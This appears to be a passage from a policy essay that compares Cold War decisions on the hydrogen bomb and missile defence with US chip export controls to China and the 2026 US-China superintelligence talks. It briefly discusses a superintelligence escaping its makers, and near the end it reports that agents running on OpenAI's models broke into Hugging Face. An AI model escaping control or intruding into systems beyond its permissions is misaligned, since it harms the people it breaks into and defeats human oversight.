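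There were also few targets big enough to need such a bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and strongly supported building the Super, conceded in a letter to Truman that only two or three Soviet cities were large enough. By McMahon's figures, an atomic bomb of the day destroyed about seven square miles, so about 17 would have covered Moscow.

### The case for a mutual pledge, and the case against

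The eight scientists disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the weapon unconditionally. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in an annex that a superbomb "should never be produced". They thought that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and that the United States could answer a Soviet superbomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. In testimony from his 1954 security clearance hearing, reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself, not only a crash version of it.

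The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but tied American restraint more closely to what others did. They suggested inviting all nations to pledge not to build it. Even without inspectors, they argued, American instruments would very probably detect a rival's test, and the United States could then retaliate with its atomic bombs. The full committee had noted that only an actual explosion would show whether a design worked. A country that cheated would therefore have to either test its bomb, and probably be detected, or rely on one that might not work. This resembles the strategy in the RAND game where both sides hold back until one sees the other cheat.

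The AEC split three to two, according to the memorandum its chairman, Lilienthal, sent to Truman (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). All five commissioners accepted that the Super had no apparent peacetime application, that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as fast as the United States, and that Americans would be able to detect the first Soviet test. They also agreed that by 1956 superbombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against building the Super. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed.

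McMahon made the most forceful case for building the Super. He argued that if it could do no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out for objection, and if it belonged to a new order of destruction, its military role had to be decisive. An attacker, he said, could drop half a dozen superbombs on the enemy's largest industrial areas and use the hundreds of atomic bombs this freed against airfields and naval bases, leaving the victim less able to hit back. He estimated that development would cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime atomic project. He complained that the opponents' advice would place "a ceiling upon our military advancement", and he dismissed a Soviet promise as "a mere paper pledge".

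His dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a bomb can kill far more civilians without adding much to a country's ability to win a war, and the scientists objected mainly to the killing. His argument about detection was stronger. He accepted that instruments would register a full superbomb test, but saw little use in learning of a Soviet bomb if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up.

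The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, warned that if the United States renounced the bomb and later changed its mind during a crisis, Moscow might read the change as a sign of hostile intent. Smyth, by contrast, thought a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

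Fear of a Soviet monopoly on the superbomb decided the matter, but nobody on the winning side showed that the United States would be better off if both countries had superbombs than if neither did. McMahon agreed that American cities were most at risk. The AEC pointed out that a ship could carry a superbomb of any size, which might leave the United States more vulnerable than Russia. On the advocates' own evidence, then, the United States would have lost little under a ceiling that both sides kept, and might have been safer.

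### Seven minutes with Truman

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. He had already made up his mind when they came to see him on 31 January 1950. "What the hell are we waiting for?" he asked, according to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, and Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. According to an early 1980s essay in The New York Review of Books, whose account probably came from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

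That question covers only the case in which the rival accelerates, where the best reply in the RAND model's payoff table is always to accelerate. Truman did not ask about the case in which both countries hold back, although the AEC had reported the idea of a mutual pledge to him in November. The same day, Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

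The essayist thinks that Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, but that his advisers left out a third, which was to propose a ban on thermonuclear tests. A ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would have left both sides free to continue theoretical work. Fermi and Rabi had raised the idea, but nobody asked them to develop it. Secrecy made things worse, since George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, never knew how many atomic bombs his own country had. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any plan looser than the existing American proposal, which required intrusive inspection, would stir up too much dissent to be approved in time. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer suggested a ban on thermonuclear tests, but the government went ahead with its own.

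Stalin might well have refused. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and would have pressed on either way. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It is weaker evidence against the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, which did not depend on Stalin's goodwill as long as Americans could detect a test and respond in time.

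### What waiting would have cost

The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device, Mike, on 1 November 1952, with a force of 10 megatons (million tons of TNT). On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, but it was probably smaller than the American fission bomb King, and its design could not be scaled up to Mike's size. The Soviet Union tested its first true superbomb in November 1955. Accounts of the date differ by a day, but Strauss (1955), then chair of the AEC, wrote to President Eisenhower on 23 November that word of the explosion had been sent to the president the day before, which points to 22 November.

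Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used this record to ask what would have happened if Truman had followed his scientists' advice. He made the argument in a 1975 magazine article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, and then in his 1976 book, *The Advisors*. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have started a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. By then the United States would have had better computers and the results of its boosting experiments, so he expected the programme to take no longer than the real one did after 1950, and perhaps less time.

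| York's scenario | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| Most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case the Americans would have finished somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. York thinks such a gap would not have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large stock of weapons typically takes several years and the United States had more factories. It also had more than 2,000 warheads in 1955, when the Soviet Union had about 200. He thinks the Soviet bomb would more likely have come later, because the Mike test showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues. There was also a small chance that the delay would have lasted until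 Eisenhower and Khrushchev could agree to do without the weapon.

The essayist in The New York Review of Books finds this persuasive "technically, but not politically". A President who had renounced the Super and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered enormous political damage. That damage would have fallen more on the President than on the country, but it matters because the President makes the decision.

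York's dates are also uncertain. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that made the superbomb possible while working on calculations for a 1951 test, which the government had planned in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without the push of 1950, they might have found it later. Historians still disagree about how Soviet designers reached the same idea, so it is also uncertain how much Mike helped them. Truman could not have known the Soviet timetable, and Strauss told him that a Soviet project begun some years earlier might be nearly finished. If the United States had begun its crash effort only after a Soviet test of a true superbomb in late 1952, it would have been nearly three years behind.

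Even then York would say that the American stock of atomic bombs was enough to deter an attack. This is the real point of disagreement, and York seems to have the better case. Soviet leaders in the early 1950s could not have struck first without expecting hundreds of atomic bombs in return. The first-mover advantage was therefore probably small, and the United States could safely have waited for proof of cheating. But waiting would have been safe because the United States was far ahead in the weapons that the ceiling would have allowed.

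### Why both sides gave up missile defence

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the American army wanted its own. President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried in 1967 to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit such systems. Kosygin could not see why anyone would restrict a weapon that saved lives. His government nevertheless signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the United States on 26 May 1972.

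The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. An area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and hold no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, though it allowed research. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards.

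Both governments had come to expect that attackers could beat a defence cheaply. In 1971 the United States began deploying submarines with Poseidon missiles, 16 to a submarine and typically ten warheads to a missile. A single submarine could fire 160 warheads at Moscow. Even if each of the 100 Soviet interceptors destroyed a warhead, 60 would still arrive, before counting decoys. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both worked on the hydrogen bomb, had explained in 1968 how simple decoys could use up a defence's interceptors.

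A defence would also have started a new race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. McNamara made this argument in public in 1967, and the two governments soon had evidence for it. The United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overcome Soviet defences. Even a defence that could not protect Moscow from the United States was a serious obstacle to a small nuclear power like Britain, which had far fewer missiles. Britain spent about £1 billion on an upgrade called Chevaline so that its missiles could still reach Moscow.

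Compliance was fairly easy to check. A missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build and are hard to hide from satellites, and the treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its work from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar that violated the treaty under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border, well before it could change the balance of power. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

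So both countries gave up little, and neither could gain much by cheating. The United States did not want its full allowance. Its one site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. The arms race continued in areas the negotiators had left open. A five-year agreement signed with the treaty froze the number of missile launchers but not how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries added thousands of warheads.

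The balance of forces also mattered. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up with the United States. The dates fit this argument, since Kosygin refused in 1967 and the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based long-range missiles by about 1970. Ferguson thinks China should want AI limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, but the Soviet example suggests that a government in that position may prefer to catch up first.

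### Reykjavik and the price of a hope

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them to be based in space.

At Reykjavik in October 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He and Reagan went on to discuss eliminating every ballistic missile, and even every nuclear weapon, within ten years. In return, Gorbachev required both countries to keep the ABM Treaty for those ten years and confine work on space defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

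Reagan saw the shield as insurance against cheating, and compared it to the gas masks that countries had kept after banning poison gas. He also offered to share the technology, which would have made the shield a gain for both countries rather than an advantage for one. Gorbachev did not believe him, remarking that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. He also had a practical reason to worry, because a shield too leaky to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Interceptors designed by a superintelligence could similarly stop the missiles that an attacker's first strike had missed.

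The expected military value of SDI was low even at the time. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze said in 1985 that a defence should be deployed only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to beat it. In 1987 the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of intensive research to learn whether beam weapons could work at all. By 1993 the government had spent about $30 billion on SDI without deploying any space weapon, and the Clinton administration replaced the programme with one aimed mostly at shorter-range missiles. Engineers did learn to destroy a warhead by hitting it directly, a technique later defences use.

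Pavel Podvig examined Soviet documents in a 2017 study and found that Soviet planners soon looked for ways to avoid an expensive race in space, mainly better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and that SDI made arms control harder. His findings run against the claim by SDI's admirers that it helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and both sides signed one that December. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991. Reagan's refusal therefore delayed these cuts but did not prevent them, although the chance to abolish ballistic missiles did not return.

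The United States left the ABM Treaty when it had little to fear from doing so, because Russia was too weak to do much in response. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, citing threats from states such as North Korea, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. This was fewer than the 100 that the treaty would have allowed at one site, but they were intended to protect the whole country, which the treaty forbade. In 2018 President Putin presented new Russian weapons, including the nuclear torpedo Poseidon, and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

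### What made the difference

| | Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | SDI, 1986 | Leaving the treaty, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness | Better than even odds that it would work | Poor against a large attack | Unknown, and doubtful to most physicists | Limited, against a few missiles |
| Ease of checking | Tests detectable, but officials distrusted a pledge | Good, by satellite | Good for tests in space, poor for laboratories | Good |
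| Who was ahead | United States in atomic bombs, unclear on the Super | Roughly equal | United States | United States, by far |
| Fear of the rival's success | Intense | Moderate | Strong in Moscow, weak in Washington | Weak |
| American decision | Build | Accept a limit | Refuse a tighter limit | Abandon the limit |

Expected effectiveness explains fairly well why governments chose to build the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but limited missile defence in 1972, since they thought the bomb would work and missile defence would not. States also signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972, and their generals had little faith in those weapons either. The ABM Treaty is therefore weak evidence that governments would give up a weapon they considered decisive.

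The refusal at Reykjavik does not fit this pattern, because SDI was the weapon least likely to work. Reagan's faith in the shield, which exceeded that of his experts, and the American lead seem to have mattered more. Because the United States was ahead, a limit would have restricted it more than the Soviet Union. This agrees with the models of the race, in which a ceiling makes the leader give up more than the follower.

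How easily compliance could be checked mattered less than one might expect. In 1949 the AEC thought it could detect a Soviet test, but nobody used this in a proposal to Moscow. Good satellites helped the ABM Treaty last, but they did not save it once Washington wanted to leave. Fear of a Soviet monopoly was probably the strongest influence in 1950, and it pushed the US government to build a weapon that its own advocates said endangered American cities most. However, these are only a few decisions by one country, and the Soviet record for 1949 is thin.

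### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The AEC could treat the Super as a purely military question. McMahon objected that all research had helped people harness nature, but he gave the point little emphasis. By contrast, companies develop AI mainly to sell to civilians. If both sides kept a ceiling on AI, neither would gain a military lead over the other, but both would lose civilian benefits, so these Cold War decisions understate what a shared ceiling would sacrifice. The decisions also involved fewer people. Truman could settle the matter in seven minutes because the government owned the laboratories, while a President today would have to restrain private firms whose customers and investors want them to continue.

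Nuclear fission might seem a closer match because it has civilian uses. Ferguson notes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors, and takes this as a warning about which uses governments favour. Comparing the counts is a loose measure, because one reactor can supply a large city with electricity for decades while a warhead sits unused. But fission shows that civilian value does not necessarily make states more willing to accept military limits.

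Neither Cold War case involved a danger like losing control of a superintelligence. The AEC worried that about ten superbombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss soon reported that later studies put the number at many hundreds. After that, the danger to the builder came from the enemy's bombs, whereas superintelligence might harm the country that built it even if no rival had one. Truman reasoned that the United States must build whatever the Soviet Union could build, which assumes that having the weapon is safer than not having it. That may be false for superintelligence, because a second project adds a second chance of disaster.

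The risk of losing control is a weaker reason for a government to hold back alone. If a Chinese system escaped its makers, Americans would suffer whether or not they had built one too. The risk therefore mainly strengthens the case for a ceiling that both sides keep. The AEC described such an option for the hydrogen bomb to Truman, but his government never proposed it to Moscow.

York's reassurance about waiting does not apply to AI either. He relied on the fact that nobody could hide a hydrogen bomb test and that going from a prototype to a stockpile would take years. A company can train a model without producing any signal like the Mike explosion, and can run thousands of copies as soon as training ends. Weapons designed by the model would still take time to build, but cyberattacks would not. A government that waited for proof of cheating might have weeks to respond, whereas Truman would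 have had years.

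## Selling AI chips to China, revenue against military advantage

The chips that train AI systems have buyers all over the world, many of them in China. Since 2022, American governments have repeatedly had to choose between revenue from selling to China and a military lead over it, so their choices give some idea of how they weigh the two. Truman did not face this choice when he decided to build the hydrogen bomb, because it had no civilian buyers.

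Most leading AI companies use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones and has them made in Taiwan. Its Hopper generation includes the H20 and the more powerful H200, and its Blackwell and Rubin generations are newer. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models, do more experiments and run more copies of its models, so a country that is short of chips will tend to fall behind in AI.

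### From a ban to a share of the revenue

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. US policy had previously been to stay a couple of generations ahead. In October the administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the restrictions as the biggest shift in decades in American policy on exporting technology to China. The official justification was largely military, but the historian Chris Miller, quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that such chips would drive progress in AI.

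The controls cost Nvidia less than one might expect. It warned investors that early restrictions put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter, then designed slower chips that fell just below the limits. When the government tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20. Its annual sales to China, including Hong Kong, rose from about $6 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $17 billion two years later. Sales would probably have grown faster without the controls, but the Biden administration could put security first without reducing Nvidia's existing revenue from China.

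In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a large loss on Nvidia by requiring a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The H20 is best suited to inference, running a model after training. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, supporters of the controls saw it as the last chokepoint in hardware. Nvidia told investors in May that it had taken a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20 stock it could no longer use. It also couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The loss was so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it.

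Three months later the administration changed its mind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. He had asked for 20%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia said that the government had published no regulation implementing the arrangement. Few Chinese companies ordered the chips, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

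### The H200 licences

In December 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. By the performance measure in American export rules, the chip is more than six times as powerful as the H20 and about a quarter as powerful as Nvidia's best Blackwell chip.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department set in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that American customers received, and Nvidia could not divert manufacturing capacity from those customers. Buyers had to pass checks, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The testing also let the government collect a 25% tariff, because the chips entered the United States from Taiwan before going on to China. Brookings notes that some commentators regard the tariff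 as an illegal fee for a licence.

Licences came much faster than deliveries. Reuters reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Brookings wrote in February that no chips had yet arrived, and Stan (2026) wrote in September that they were still not being delivered (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Nvidia then reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Stan's and Nvidia's accounts can both be right if most of the sales came in the last five weeks of the quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those sales would amount to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved.

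A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion comes to about $600 million, roughly a hundredth of 1% of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects each year. Even if every approved chip had reached China at that price, the tariff would have raised less than $6 billion. Tariff revenue is too small to explain the policy, so the remaining explanations are Nvidia's revenue, the wider trade relationship with China, and arguments that selling chips was good for security.

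### Beijing turns most of them away

Beijing caused much of the gap between approvals and deliveries. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in November because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese companies needed the computing power, but their government wanted to rely less on American technology.

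This policy began with the H20. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and in September it told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia product. Beijing has also spent heavily on a domestic alternative. In 2024 it set up its third state investment fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Huawei, the country's main supplier of AI chips, has been under American sanctions since 2019.

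Beijing has therefore accepted slower progress for its AI companies now in exchange for independence later. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it appears, because Beijing could turn down licensed chips partly because its companies were renting and smuggling better ones. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies got about 24% of the country's AI computing power by renting chips in other countries, most of all in Malaysia. Smuggling supplied additional chips. In March American prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China.

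Protecting Huawei also has an ordinary commercial benefit, so Beijing's refusal does not show how much it values military independence alone.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close the rental route. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced GPUs anywhere in the world if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power used in the export rules. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. Mint reports that companies already renting out more than this have 90 days to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers, and that chips used for social media and other commercial purposes are exempt. The exemption is meant to protect civilian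 uses, but a chip that runs a shopping app can also be used to train a hacking model.

The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without explaining why. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia expected no effect on total revenue, because it already had more orders for its newest chips than it could fill. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, saying the rule "sets everyone back in China".

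Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the announcement. Trump told Fox News that week that the United States had sold China only "semi-obsolete" chips and could allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once something better had replaced them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention the chip restrictions, though Beijing had threatened countermeasures two days before. By 3 December Trump was saying that China should not get two forthcoming Nvidia chips that would surpass Blackwell (EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026)). His position after the summit was to sell China older chips and withhold the best, so whether a chip could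 be sold depended on its age.

| Date | American decision | Reason officials gave | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict advanced chips | Keep the largest possible lead | $400 million of Nvidia's sales in one quarter |
| April 2025 | Stop H20 sales | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | $4.5 billion charge and about $10.5 billion of lost sales over two quarters |
| July and August 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Trade deal, and keeping China on American technology | 15% of revenue for the government |
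| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allow H200 sales | Strengthen the American technology industry | 25% tariff, on $2.4 billion of sales by October 2026 |
| November 2026 | Restrict rental of chips abroad | Stop Chinese companies getting round the controls | $44 billion to $62 billion (Jefferies), or nothing (Nvidia) |

### Money first, or security by other means

The simplest reading is that the US government put security first in 2022 and revenue first in 2025. Trump negotiated a share of the revenue, made chips part of a trade deal, and approved sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang was still arguing in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would harm the United States.

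The administration's defenders say the sales were a security strategy. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own, Transformer reports. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese engineers write their software for Nvidia chips, Huawei loses customers and the revenue it needs to improve. Washington also keeps the option of cutting China off in a crisis. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an otherwise critical opinion piece in The Business Times, calls the risk of giving Huawei a protected home market the strongest argument against the controls.

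The tariff fits badly with the strategy of making Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, because a 25% higher price for Nvidia's chips makes Huawei's more attractive. The limit on quantity has the same effect. The strategy also requires Chinese companies to buy the chips, and Beijing had already shown with the H20 that it might refuse.

Rented chips would have served the strategy much better. They sat outside China, American companies could stop supplying their owners, and Chinese companies were eager to use them. When the Commerce Department restricted rental in November 2026, it threatened up to a quarter of China's computing power at once, as the theory of dependence predicted. But a government can use this kind of leverage only once. Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will have good reason to buy from Huawei, and Beijing will feel it was right to keep the H200s in Hong Kong.

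The record of these years is also consistent with a government that valued security steadily while the cost of restricting chip sales changed. Stopping H20 sales in 2025 cost Nvidia billions because nobody else wanted the chips. In November 2026 Nvidia could sell its whole output elsewhere, so a stricter rule cost it little. Beijing had also responded by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which are used in missiles and fighter jets as well as electric cars. The 2025 deal therefore did not simply trade security for money, because a shortage of rare-earth magnets would have hurt American arms manufacturers too.

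Both sides had lobbyists. Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and reportedly gave $25 million towards a White House ballroom, according to a Democratic congressman quoted by The Business Times. Transformer notes that RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two think tanks that shaped Biden's policy, had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks. It also notes that Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

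A scandal also affected the timing. In November 2026 Huang admitted an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and whose former company was under investigation over chip smuggling. He says he never believed she was a spy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. The scandal helped Congress to agree on stricter controls, though it revealed nothing new about the military value of an H200. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that leaders had cleared three export control bills to go into the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block chip licences as it can block arms sales.

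### Whether superintelligence is near

Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts" and told The New York Times that the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". Brookings replied in February 2026 that the right policy depends on whether superintelligence is close, a question it took from an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman. If progress is accelerating towards superintelligence, delaying China by a few years might let American companies get there first and gain a lasting advantage. If progress has levelled off, strict controls mostly shift sales from American companies to Chinese ones.

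A government can choose a policy without being sure how near superintelligence is. Suppose that the United States would gain 1 from selling the chips if superintelligence were distant, and lose 20 if it were near. Selling would be worthwhile only if the chance that it was near were below 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the loss were 5 instead of 20, the threshold would rise to about 17%. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, so he could favour selling even if he valued a decisive advantage as highly as Sullivan does.

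Brookings also argued that AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall", but Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Neither is a superintelligence, but a government that relaxed its controls because it thought progress had stopped would have to reconsider. Brookings cited strong Chinese models, including one that it says relied entirely on Chinese chips, as evidence that the controls did not work. However, The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, some of China's progress reflects poor enforcement and is weak evidence of what China could do without American hardware.

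The argument also omits the military uses of weaker AI. If progress stopped, China's models would catch up, as they would under a cap. Chips might then matter less for reaching superintelligence but more for everything else, because the country with more chips could run more copies of its models.

### Chips and a shared ceiling

Chip controls shift the balance of power by slowing one country, whereas a ceiling on superintelligence stops both. In the example built on RAND's model of the race, the first country gets 150 and the second gets 10, so a control that raised a country's chance of being first from 50% to 60% would be worth 14 to it. Without the military prize, it would be worth 4. Washington's willingness to pay for controls is therefore evidence that it values being ahead, but weak evidence about a ceiling that both sides keep, under which neither would be first.

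The military advantage at stake in these decisions was also much smaller than what superintelligence could provide. When the administration stopped H20 sales, it judged that a small addition to the American lead was worth more than about $10 billion of Nvidia's revenue. When it approved the H200, it judged that what it got in return was worth losing a somewhat larger part of the lead. Neither decision shows how much it would value superintelligence, just as a country's sale of older fighter jets doesn't show that it would sell its nuclear missiles.

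The two policies also differ in how they affect civilians. The Cairo Review objects that American controls ignore AI's benefits to medicine and climate science in China, and that the Chinese companies building the best models are civilian. It may underestimate how easily an army could use those companies' models, but a chip shortage does hold back hospitals as well as the military. A cap on capability would let hospitals use every system below it, so China could probably give up the same military potential with less harm to civilians.

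A cap on AI capabilities would make it harder for the United States to give up its advantage in chips, because that would be one of its few remaining leads. A large Chinese stockpile of chips would also let China exceed the cap sooner if it broke the agreement. American negotiators might want to keep export controls for both reasons. Beijing could reasonably reply that it was being asked to stop at the same level as the United States with fewer chips.

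Beijing also has grounds to doubt that an American promise would last. Within nine months, Washington stopped H20 sales, allowed them again and approved a better chip, which Nvidia stopped shipping less than a year later. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing regards Trump as its best hope of limiting further controls, and he leaves office in January 2029. Beijing will not rely on future chip shipments, so it is unlikely to rely on an American pledge about superintelligence unless it can check for itself that Washington is keeping it.

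## The United States and China talks on superintelligence in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the end of November they had set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and had reached a spoken understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. None of this limits how capable AI may become, so neither government has yet had to say what it would want in return for such a limit.

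### What the two governments agreed

During the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they planned a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and said Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. CNBC (2026), which broadcast the interview, titled one clip with his claim that Washington could hold the talks because it was ahead. A limit takes more from a leader than from a follower, so his confidence makes sense if he expected the talks to preserve the US lead.

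The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue five days later and described its purpose as improving AI governance. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

The September summit named the dialogue and added the incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026), says the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super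 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other.

Even a loosely defined channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. Both countries would benefit from this without giving up any weapons. The channel does have a small military disadvantage, because a government that reports an incident reveals what its AI can do.

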